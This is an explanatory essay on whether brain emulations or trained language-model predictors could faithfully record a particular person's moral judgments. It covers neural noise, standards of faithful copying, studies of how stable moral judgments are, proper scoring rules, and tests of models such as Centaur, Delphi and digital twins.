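# Brain emulation and trained predictors as records of a person's moral judgment

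## What are the two kinds of record, and why would anyone keep one?

A record of a person's judgment is anything people can consult later for an answer meant to be that person's own. A diary or living will can serve this purpose, but only for the matters its writer thought to cover. Two technologies could extend such records to questions that nobody asked the person in time. A brain emulation simulates a particular brain's causal mechanism in enough detail that the simulation's behaviour follows from that mechanism. A learned predictor is a model trained on data about a person, or about people in general, to output the answer the person would give; it need not work as a brain does. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but learned predictors exist, and researchers already test them against real people's survey answers.

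Formally, a record takes a question q and the circumstances c in which it is asked, and returns a probability P(a | q, c) for each possible answer a. The circumstances include how long the person may think and what help is available. The online essay *implementing our considered judgment* uses a similar setup, in which the author's answer depends on the question and on a source of advice the author may consult. The author and the surroundings stay fixed, as if the same two days happened over and over.

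The output has to give a probability for each possible answer because people don't always answer the same question the same way. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,052 US adults answered questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey, and answered them again two weeks later. The two sets of answers agreed 79.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement is measurement error, some is real uncertainty, and some may be people changing their minds. If a person would answer yes seven times out of ten, a record that always returned yes would match most of their answers but be wrong about how likely they are to say yes.

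Ana is an invented person who answered 10,000 moral questions about promises, debts, punishment, the treatment of animals and much else, and then died. Someone now wants to know her view on a question she was never asked, whether a mind that can copy itself should have one vote per copy.

### Brain emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator mimics a program or machine by reproducing its low-level functions.

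The work has three steps. In the first, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, participants favoured a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. At the resolution needed to see individual connections, a scan of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues).

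In the second step, modellers give every part an equation. They may model a neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, or in much more detail, with its own ion channels. The equations contain quantities such as the strength of each connection. Modellers estimate some of these from the scan and tune the rest until the model reproduces recordings of the brain's activity.

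The third step is to run the model forward. The computer uses the present state of all the parts and any input from the senses to calculate their state a moment later, then repeats the process. To ask an emulated Ana about votes, someone would have to deliver the question through simulated ears or eyes and read the reply from the signals her brain would have sent to her mouth or hands. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore include a body simulation, and possibly a simulated environment, among the requirements.

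Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a database of low-level facts about a brain, together with the local rules by which each part changes, is enough to emulate it. On this view, nobody has to know where Ana's views on voting sit or have any theory of moral judgment. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some understanding is necessary in practice, if only to know which facts to collect.

Their definition also separates emulation from simulation. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t and I its inputs. The next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the visible behaviour is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if, given a matching starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, its rule for moving between states is f itself, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Read strictly, this would rule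 out any chaotic system, since tiny differences at the start grow until the two runs diverge. Brains are probably chaotic in places, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, on which the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy may then differ from the original on a given day, but it stays within the range of what the original might have done.

Ana's death limits what brain emulation could do for her. The proposals described in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people after death, start from a preserved brain, so they could help Ana only if someone preserved hers. Critics of one influential proposal, which relies on electron microscopy, object that the scans contain no molecular information. Recordings of brain activity can come only from a living brain. Without them, as Zanichelli and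 colleagues note, modellers must infer the missing quantities from structure alone, and many remain undetermined. Real progress has so far been limited to small animals such as worms and flies. For humans, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years.

### Learned predictors and language models

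A learned predictor also takes three steps: collect the person's answers, train a model on them, and query it. The online essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes the general method, imitation learning, as recording what a person did in various circumstances and training a program to predict the actions from the circumstances.

In training, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer to each of Ana's 10,000 questions, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer she chose. If the model gave her answer 80%, the penalty is about 0.22; if it gave her answer 10%, the penalty is about 2.3. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many times. Scoring probabilities matters because, if the model produced only one answer and Ana had given another,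 nobody could tell from that alone whether she might well have given the model's answer on a different day.

Most predictors of people's opinions now start from a language model, a program trained with this same penalty to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. It writes by picking a word according to its predicted probabilities, adding the word to the text and predicting again. The training text comes from books, websites and social media, so it includes many people arguing, confessing and giving advice. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) says the models can mimic human language and thinking "to varying degrees" because of this material, and acknowledges that the point is contested.

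After this training, a language model doesn't imitate anyone in particular. Park and colleagues used two methods to make a model imitate specific people. In the main one, an automated interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours, on subjects from childhood to politics, producing a transcript averaging about 6,500 words. To make a prediction, the researchers put the transcript into the model's prompt (the text it works from) with an instruction to imitate that person, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. In the second method, they trained a model further on other participants' answers to the same questions they wanted to predict. For 200 people, they also had the simulations give a probability for each answer option, the kind of output that P(a | q, c) requires.

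A predictor of Ana made in this way would draw mostly on other people. Her 10,000 answers would steer a model that got its general knowledge of moral argument from strangers, and the model would fall back on that knowledge wherever her answers gave no guidance. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the danger with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The researchers base this on how much less information a diary holds than a brain, not on an experiment. Some designs combine the two approaches, such as the "middle way" of *WBE and DRL*, an essay on using brain recordings to guide the training of ordinary networks.

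### Reasons for keeping a record

The oldest reason to keep a record is that the person can no longer answer questions. Families and executors already guess at what a dead or unconscious relative would have wanted, and a record would give them firmer evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom mention back-up copies of people among the motives for emulation.

Living people can also be too slow to consult. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* outlines a scheme in which researchers ask people many questions about what they want, train a model of their values on the answers, and then optimise an AI system to score well according to that model. The optimisation can require far more verdicts than people could give, so the model gives them.

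A more ambitious use is to base an AI system's goals on what people would conclude after reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes it as specifying a way to determine what we value instead of specifying the values themselves. This appeals because nobody has to get ethics right in advance. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an early version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. According to LessWrong's reference entry of the same name, the AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and would look for the desires on which humanity converges. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state such a goal precisely, without claiming that it solved the problem of controlling AI.

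Schemes like these need a record of judgment, even if their designers don't call it that, and an error in the record would pass into the system's goals, where it might stay for a long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to it, institutions run by advanced AI could faithfully pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years. This is a claim about what is feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it.

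### New questions and new circumstances

A case is off-distribution for a model when it is unlike the cases the model was trained or tested on. For a record of judgment, either the question or the circumstances in which it is asked can be off-distribution, and the two should be distinguished.

Ana's question about votes is new in content, because the idea of a person behind "one person, one vote" was not formed with someone who becomes forty people over a weekend in mind. The researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the general problem of extending a concept to new cases concept extrapolation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of an AI that has learned to recognise pictures of hot dogs and then meets a new combination of sausage and bread. Somebody can simply decide whether that counts as a hot dog, but for votes the record is supposed to show how Ana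 would extend the concept.

Even a familiar question, such as whether to keep a promise to a friend, can become harder to answer in new circumstances. Someone might think about it for far longer than anyone normally does. Commenters on *distinctions when discussing utility functions* consider deliberation lasting from 1 hour to 10,000 hours. The person might also run as software at enormous speed, or have no body. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion of Christiano's proposal, one commenter imagines being shut in a box for life to settle a single moral question, and expects resentment or mental illness to spoil the answer after about ten years. Another participant replies that the person would have vast computing power and could build a pleasant place to work, but grants that values might shift in other ways. For example, someone who discovered that they existed only in a hypothetical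 might come to care more about hypothetical people.

These problems affect the two records to different degrees. An emulation answers new questions with the same brain that answered the old ones, and *Alignment as uploading with more steps* gives this as the reason to expect it to generalise. But its circumstances are new from the moment it is switched on. The same essay warns that an emulation would drift away from its original over time, and that one run 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane. A predictor does not go through such changes. It predicts what Ana would have answered in the kind of setting where she answered before, because its data about her come only from that kind of setting. The data therefore contain nothing about how her answers would change in another.

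Ana's question involves both kinds of novelty. Sandberg and Bostrom expect copyable brains to have immense economic effects, and an emulated Ana would be one of those brains. She would be answering a question about her own voting rights, which the living Ana never had reason to do. If she favoured one vote per copy, her questioners could not easily tell whether they had heard Ana's judgment or that of somebody whose interests had changed.

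So one question is which record would stay faithful to Ana here, meaning it would give each answer about as often as she would have in the same circumstances. The other is what a predictor becomes as it improves. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* hypothesizes that a model which must get a person's preferences right across a vast range of tasks will eventually contain a full emulation of that person. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition allows a different outcome, in which a system gives Ana's answer to every question anyone could ask it but reaches those answers by a rule she never used.

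## What is a faithful answer to a question the person never faced?

If Ana were still alive and a visitor asked her and a perfect emulation of her brain the same question at the same moment, they could give different answers. Whether a synapse, the junction between two neurons, passes on a signal depends partly on chance, and networks of neurons can turn a tiny difference into a large one.

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, measured how fast two runs from the same starting state diverge in a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the complete state of the model and restarted it twice from that state, with different random numbers for the noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages had drifted more than half as far apart as in two unrelated runs. When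 they removed the noise and added a single extra spike in one neuron, the runs still diverged, but more slowly. London, Roth and colleagues, in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, found that small disturbances are also amplified in the cortex of living rats.

Voltages can diverge without changing the answer. In Nolte and colleagues' model, weak input of the kind that carries sensory signals briefly overcame the chaos, and neurons fired at nearly the same times in every run. Ana would presumably condemn torturing animals for fun whatever her neurons had been doing a second earlier. When she is torn, small differences might decide her answer, though nobody has traced noise of this kind all the way to a moral judgment.

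### Two standards that allow for noise

Sandberg and Bostrom would accept a copy whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. But modelling errors, unlike noise, may all go in the same direction. In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) worries about a simulation that gets serotonin, a signalling chemical, slightly wrong everywhere and so turns the person into a psychopath, even though the error at each synapse would be small enough to accept. Suppose a million synapses each have an error of one unit. If the errors are random in direction, they mostly cancel and typically total about 1,000 units, the square root of a million. If every synapse releases one unit too much, they total 1,000,000.

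Yudkowsky's own standard depends on what people want the simulation for. A simulation is adequate if using it instead of the original gives them the same expected value, to within a small margin ε. The standard refers to value because chaos guarantees that the outputs will differ, so somebody must decide which differences matter. For example, a brain computes, in a sense, whether its total number of synapse activations is odd or even, but no one would mind if a copy got that wrong.

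This standard is hard to check. Yudkowsky would like a test that works on single neurons and small patches of cortex, because an AI that tested millions of whole simulated brains might be creating people and killing them ten seconds later. But a skew that is the same throughout the brain is hardest to notice in a small patch. The standard also has an awkward consequence for records of judgment. If Ana's family wanted the record only to divide her estate, a simulation with her views on property and somebody else's views on everything else would be adequate. So would a sensible stranger whose decisions served the family as well as hers.

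In a comment on Yudkowsky's proposal, Christiano suggested a standard that doesn't depend on what the copy is for. A judge who sees only inputs and outputs should find it hard to tell the copy from the original. The judge should be about as capable as whoever builds the copy, and the builder should try to fool the judge. Chaos doesn't prevent a copy from meeting this standard, because its answers don't have to match the original's one by one.

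Suppose Ana would say yes to one vote per copy 70% of the time. The judge receives one answer, which is equally likely to come from Ana or from the copy. If the copy also returns yes 70% of the time, the judge can do no better than chance. If the copy always returns yes, the judge should guess "copy" after a yes and "Ana" after a no, and will be right 65% of the time. With ten answers from the same source, each from a fresh start, the judge's accuracy rises above 98%, because Ana would say yes all ten times only about 3% of the time.

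A good judge could also catch the serotonin problem, given enough questions. Suppose Ana would answer yes 70% of the time to each of 10,000 questions, and the skew makes the copy one percentage point more likely to answer yes to each. Nobody could notice this on a single question, but over all of them it adds about 100 yeses, while chance alone would typically move the total by about 46.

A weak judge, however, would pass a bad copy, and even a strong one could miss a difference that appears only in situations nobody thought to test. Christiano thought a powerful judge would probably find any difference that really mattered, and predicted that Yudkowsky would call this far too hard to count on. A simpler problem in Ana's case is that she is dead, so no one can ask her the question about votes and give the judge her reply. Christiano's standard still gives the clearest meaning to "faithful",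 and Yudkowsky's is useful for deciding how much error is acceptable for a particular use.

### How steady are moral judgments?

Ana's 70% is invented, but real people also change their answers. The usual measure of this is test-retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then repeated them six to eight days later with the characters' names changed so that fewer people would remember the stories. Participants rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). The ratings from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.66. Between rounds, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, moving from "should" to "should not" or back. These reversals averaged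 3.6 points.

Most of the changes don't seem to result from persuasion. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, those who had already changed a rating were more likely to change again, which would be odd if a good reason had led them to a settled view. Participants who reported changing their minds after thinking about the cases or discussing them accounted for only about 17% of the changes. Some of the rest may be measurement error, since people don't always take invented dilemmas seriously.

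People judge easy cases much more consistently than hard ones. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, which analyzed 52 people, participants chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time in three uncontroversial cases. In three controversial cases, they did so 86 to 88% of the time on average, and individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice, so haste is a poor explanation for the changes. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that answers to repeated cases changed about 6 to 20% of the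 time.

The order of questions also affects people's answers, and philosophical training doesn't seem to prevent this. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Respondents considered two ways to save five people from a runaway boxcar: diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person, or pushing a hiker into its path. When the diversion came first, 24% rated the two acts as morally equivalent, compared with 45% when it came second. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, the figure rose from 26% to 56% across this pair of cases and a variant with a trapdoor, although that comparison involved only 99 people.

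Wording had an even larger effect in the same survey. The respondents read about a disaster and chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of the philosophers preferred the gamble. When the same options described how many would be saved, 32% did. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Half of all respondents were told to consider different versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took up to twice as long as the others, but the effects were no smaller.

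It is debatable whether this counts as bias. David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would give them a good reason to prefer the safe option. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the effect should then have been equally strong in whichever disaster came second, and probably weaker among experts, who know that the numbers in such puzzles are meant to be exact. These comparisons are also between different people who saw different versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that such designs can't accurately measure the size of framing effects, and they tested the same people under different framings instead.

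A record of judgment has to treat the preceding questions and the exact wording as part of the circumstances c. If reading about the hiker first would have changed Ana's opinion of the diversion, a faithful record should change its answer too. Ignoring the order might be more admirable, but it would make the record less accurate.

### Scoring a record of someone who wavers

A researcher tests two records of Ana on the question about votes by comparing one answer from each with a single real answer from her. The first record answers yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time, at random, just as she would. The second always answers yes. The first matches Ana 58% of the time, because the chance that both answers are yes is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the chance that both are no is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The second matches whenever Ana says yes, which is 70% of the time.

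So the record that leaves out Ana's doubt scores higher. It also agrees with her more often than she agrees with herself on a retest, which is 58% of the time for this question. If she gives her more common answer with probability p, the constant record's expected agreement exceeds the faithful one's by (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is zero only when she is certain or evenly split. A record that always gives the likelier answer can therefore exceed the person's test-retest agreement, which people often treat as a ceiling on how well any record can do. The 79.5% agreement that Park and colleagues measured is a limit only for a record that varies its answers as the person does.

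Published measures of stability need the same care. Boerstler and colleagues report the share of answers that match a person's usual choice, which for Ana would be 70%. Someone who scores 86% on that measure would give the same answer on two occasions only about 76% of the time. Keswani and colleagues scored predictive models by plain error rate, and for one type of model the rate was 16 percentage points higher among the least steady participants than among the steadiest. We can't tell from the error rate alone how much of that gap comes from the model and how much from the participants' own inconsistency.

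The remedy is to score each record's probabilities. One suitable score is the logarithmic penalty used to train predictors. If the true probability of yes is 0.7 and the record assigns it a probability r, the average penalty is −[0.7 ln r + 0.3 ln(1 − r)]. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives 0.7/r = 0.3/(1 − r), so r = 0.7. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when, as here, giving the true probability earns the best average score.

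| Stated probability of yes | Share of Ana's answers matched by the likelier answer | Average logarithmic penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 70% | 0.66 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 70% | 1.39 |

All four records match Ana's answers equally often if each returns its likelier answer, so accuracy can't separate them, but the penalty can. A record that gives yes a probability of 100% gets an infinite penalty, because sooner or later Ana will say no.

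If Ana answered every question only once, even a proper score can't show whether a record's penalty comes from her own inconsistency or from gaps in the record. Suppose the average penalty over her 10,000 questions is 0.61. She might be torn on every question, with a 70% chance of saying yes, and the record might give that probability exactly. Or she might have a settled answer to every question, and the record might capture only that she says yes to 70% of them. Repeating questions would distinguish the two cases, since she would agree with herself 58% of the time in the first and always in the second. This is a reason to ask some questions twice when building a record of a living person.

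### Is there a stored answer to recover?

Ana can have some probability of saying yes to a question without already holding a view on it. Many psychologists, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic prominent among them, have argued that people often construct their preferences while answering. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's best-known evidence, which comes from gambling, the bet many people prefer depends on the question. They choose a bet with a good chance of a modest win over a long shot at a bigger one, yet put a higher price on the long shot when asked what each bet is worth to them.

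Keswani and colleagues raise the same possibility about kidney allocation. The participants who gave steady answers tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They might have been forming their preferences through practice, or they might have been getting tired. Keswani and colleagues concede that they can't tell which from a record of choices without the reasons.

A rival explanation for much of the wavering is that people have fairly fixed priorities and a little noise tips the close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight they gave each feature of a patient. In the controversial cases, answers were least steady when those weights made the two patients nearly equal. People seem to differ in Keswani and colleagues' data. Splitting the participants at the median, they found 55 whose answers were unsteady although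 the models fitted to their separate sessions largely agreed, which fits fixed priorities plus noise. For another 153, both the answers and the fitted models were unsteady. These people may have been constructing their priorities afresh, or answering carelessly.

Ana seems more likely to construct an opinion on votes for copies when asked than to have one already, since she never had reason to consider the matter. If so, neither a scan of her brain nor her 10,000 answers contains a finished opinion. There would still be a fact about how she would have responded in each set of circumstances, and a faithful record could still get it right. But her answer would depend more on the circumstances. She might say no if the question began with a candidate who makes a million copies the night before an election, and yes if it began with forty copies who had since led forty separate lives. Whoever words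 the question would therefore partly determine her answer.

### When the faithful answer is a bad one

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, compares people to machine-learning models, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. Human values took shape in a limited range of situations. Dai suspects that people's judgments may be little better than random outside that range, and that sudden power or persuasive but wrong arguments could push people there. One of Dai's examples is a computer game in which seemingly conscious creatures have accidentally evolved. May the player turn it off? Does saving the game first help if the player never means to resume it? Does it matter if identical creatures live in other copies of the game?

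Ana's question belongs with these. If she would have judged it badly, an emulation that preserved her judgment and a predictor that matched it would judge it badly too, so making either more faithful would not correct the mistake.

Some researchers think Dai overstates the danger. They argue that explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very different from those they evolved in, and that it can warn them when a gut reaction is unreliable. Dai accepts that slow reasoning and instinct can check each other, but notes that both can err in the same direction. Careful reasoning might also take a long time to reach the right answer, and might do so only for the few people who are unusually good at it.

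It is also unclear what would make Ana's answer a mistake. When an image classifier labels a cat as a dog, people can check the animal and see the error. If Ana's own values are the standard, there may be nothing outside them to check her answer against. Someone who believes in objective moral truth can say that she got it wrong. Others can appeal only to the answer Ana would give with more time and information, which is a different answer for a record to capture.

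### First answers and answers after reflection

Let c₁ be the circumstances in which Ana replies at once, and c₂ those in which she first spends a month reading and arguing with friends. P(a | q, c₁) and P(a | q, c₂) can differ, so a record could be faithful to one and badly wrong about the other. The experiments on stability and question order are mostly evidence about c₁. An executor who wants to know how Ana would have reacted might be content with her answer in c₁, but a scheme that bases an AI system's goals on people's considered views needs answers more like those given in c₂.

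There may be no single answer that Ana would reach on reflection, because the same arguments could lead her to different conclusions depending on which she meets first. Suppose she begins with the objection that a rich person could buy an election by making copies. She decides that votes belong to the original person, and when she later reads that each copy has a life of its own and must live under the law, she concludes that copies should be protected in other ways. If she reads about the copies' lives first, she may decide that anyone who must obey a law should have a say in it, and then treat the danger of bought elections as a reason to restrict copying.

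The experimental evidence for this is mixed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which philosophers read cases influenced the general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a later, larger survey, they looked for this effect on the doctrine of double effect, here the principle that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect. They found no such effect among philosophers, 59% of whom endorsed the principle after one order and 62% after the other. But the cases the philosophers had read did seem to influence whether they endorsed a different principle, that harming one person to help others is better when done face to face. Of those who had read about dropping someone through a trapdoor, 32% endorsed it, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing the hiker. The median time on a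 case ranged from 33 to 98 seconds across case types and experimental conditions, so these results can't show whether a month of thought would remove such effects or make them permanent.

If the order does matter, a faithful record of Ana's reflective judgment has to account for it. Suppose she would answer yes 90% of the time after one reading order and 30% after the other. If the two orders are equally likely, the correct overall probability is 60%, but that isn't her probability after either order. Her questioners would learn more by asking for the two figures separately. Wei Dai has suggested relying on an idealised person, such as an emulation in a familiar, safe environment with other people. That could keep manipulators away from Ana, but someone would still have to decide what she reads first. If she decides for herself, her choice will depend on what she has already read.

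## How well do trained models predict people's moral judgments, familiar and unfamiliar?

A predictor of Ana's judgment could learn from what she told an interviewer, the choices people made in experiments, or the verdicts people gave on described acts. Researchers have tested all three approaches on real people. The scores depend heavily on whether a test concerns people in general or one particular person, and on how closely the questions resemble the model's training data.

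### Prompting a model with a person's own answers

The simplest method puts information about a person in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Park and colleagues tested how much different kinds of information help, from demographic details to the two-hour interviews. They gave the information to Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 Anthropic model, and scored its answers to 150 General Social Survey questions. Their second method trains a model on other participants' answers, and for this they used Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model.

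| What the prediction drew on | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, plus training on other people's answers to the same questions (Qwen) | 75.2% |
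| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on a person's age, race and politics were hardly more accurate than giving everybody the most popular answer. The person's interview transcript added about nine points, and adding survey answers brought the gain to about 12. The researchers had removed questions that largely repeated the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

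An earlier version of the study reported 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this meant 85% of the rate at which people reproduced their own answers. On that scale, the current interview version scores about 87% and the combined version about 92%.

The survey covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, which are quite different from moral dilemmas. The same participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they could share, trust or cooperate at some cost to themselves. The interviews did not improve predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined simulation missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for the version with only demographic details and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The simulated players' choices were closer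 than the real players' to those that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show which values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

The method behind the 75.2% score requires other people's answers to the question being predicted. Ana's question about votes is new to her, but researchers could collect answers to it from living people. The model would then learn how other people's views on promises and punishment tend to relate to their views on copies, and use that pattern to predict Ana's answer.

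### Fine-tuning on recorded choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower body of data) to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues wrote out 160 experiments as text, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, to predict each choice from everything the participant had seen and done so far. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total.

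The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. On the logarithmic penalty, where lower is better, Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. A model would average 0.44 if it always gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and 0.58 if it always gave that choice about 56%.

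Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from its training data. It predicted people's choices better than Llama when a familiar task had a new story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships, and on logical reasoning, a subject they had deliberately left out. It also did well on six further experiments, including one on moral decisions. All of these were psychology experiments in which people chose among set options, so they don't show how Centaur would handle an open-ended moral question.

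Centaur learns about an individual only from that person's earlier choices in the same session. Its training data include little about participants' age, personality or background, which Binz and colleagues want to change.

Critics mostly object to the idea that Centaur explains how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people choose and could fit almost any data with regular patterns, human or not. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a set of economic games, it correctly predicted 64% of people's choices but only 35% of an artificial agent's. But Centaur had been trained on human data, and the objection is that the same training on the agent's data would have fitted the agent just as easily. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines one experiment in which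 some people repeat whatever earned a reward last time and others plan ahead. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of the two strategies, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning.

None of this is a fault in a record of judgment, which only has to return the right answers. But it means the evidence for Centaur's accuracy is its test scores, which are a weaker guide the more a question differs from those in the tests.

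### Training on moral verdicts

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations, most of them from educated, white American crowdworkers. Delphi is built on T5, a language model that Google released in 2019, and returns a short verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, so it is old by the standards of the field.

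Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts 92.8% of the time on situations held out from the same collection as its training data. GPT-4, without special training, matched them 79.5% of the time. Delphi still reached 86.9% when trained on a thousandth of the data, fewer than 2,000 judgments. Most everyday verdicts seem to be predictable from a language model's earlier training once it has learned the format and the general standard.

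Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple acts. For example, Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Whenever an added detail changed people's verdict, Delphi's changed in the same direction. When the researchers also counted the size of the change, Delphi's verdicts matched people's 74.5% of the time.

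Delphi did worse on questions from the public. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. It also gave website visitors racist and pro-genocidal answers. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi sometimes makes mistakes people rarely make, especially on unusual questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. They reduced its social biases by collecting new judgments on the kinds of question it had answered badly, but this works only after someone has noticed the failure.

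*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the first Delphi paper, argues that a high score on held-back examples is good evidence about other situations only if the collection is a representative sample of situations that call for moral judgment. It is unclear how anyone could establish that. The collection also mixes moral verdicts with medical advice and religious rules. For example, Delphi gives negative verdicts on drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy and on drinking coffee if you are a Mormon.

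### Predicting people in general and predicting one person

A record of Ana's moral judgment has to predict what Ana would say, which is harder than predicting what a group of people would say, as Delphi does. Common ways of scoring can hide the difference.

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate three acts from −4 (very wrong) to +4 (very good). Ana gives a theft −4, a white lie −1 and a rescue +4. Ben gives −3, 0 and +3. A model has learned that people dislike theft and admire rescues, but it has no data on Ana or Ben, so it predicts −3.5, −0.5 and +3.5 for both. Its predictions correlate above 0.99 with each person's ratings, but they don't show that Ana is harsher than Ben about white lies.

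Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured the second kind of knowledge in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin here is a language model given a lot of information about one person so that it can answer in that person's place. Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and asked the twins the same questions.

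The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of closeness where 1 is a perfect match. This was only slightly above the 0.746 for a model with only demographic details and the 0.734 for a model with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. For each outcome, the researchers also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. The average was 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, compared with 0.15 for demographic details alone. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best version reached only 0.23. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur is based on an older Llama model.

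Peng and colleagues found that the twins did better on outcomes about conflict or helping others, which is encouraging for moral questions. The twins did worse where one answer was clearly more respectable, and seemed to choose that answer more often than people did. This would be a reasonable concern for Ana's questioners, because moral questions often have a respectable answer, and a record should also preserve a person's less respectable views.

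The study also suggests that the twins' performance may have depended partly on descriptions of famous experiments in their training data. People tend to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not at all in a newly designed one.

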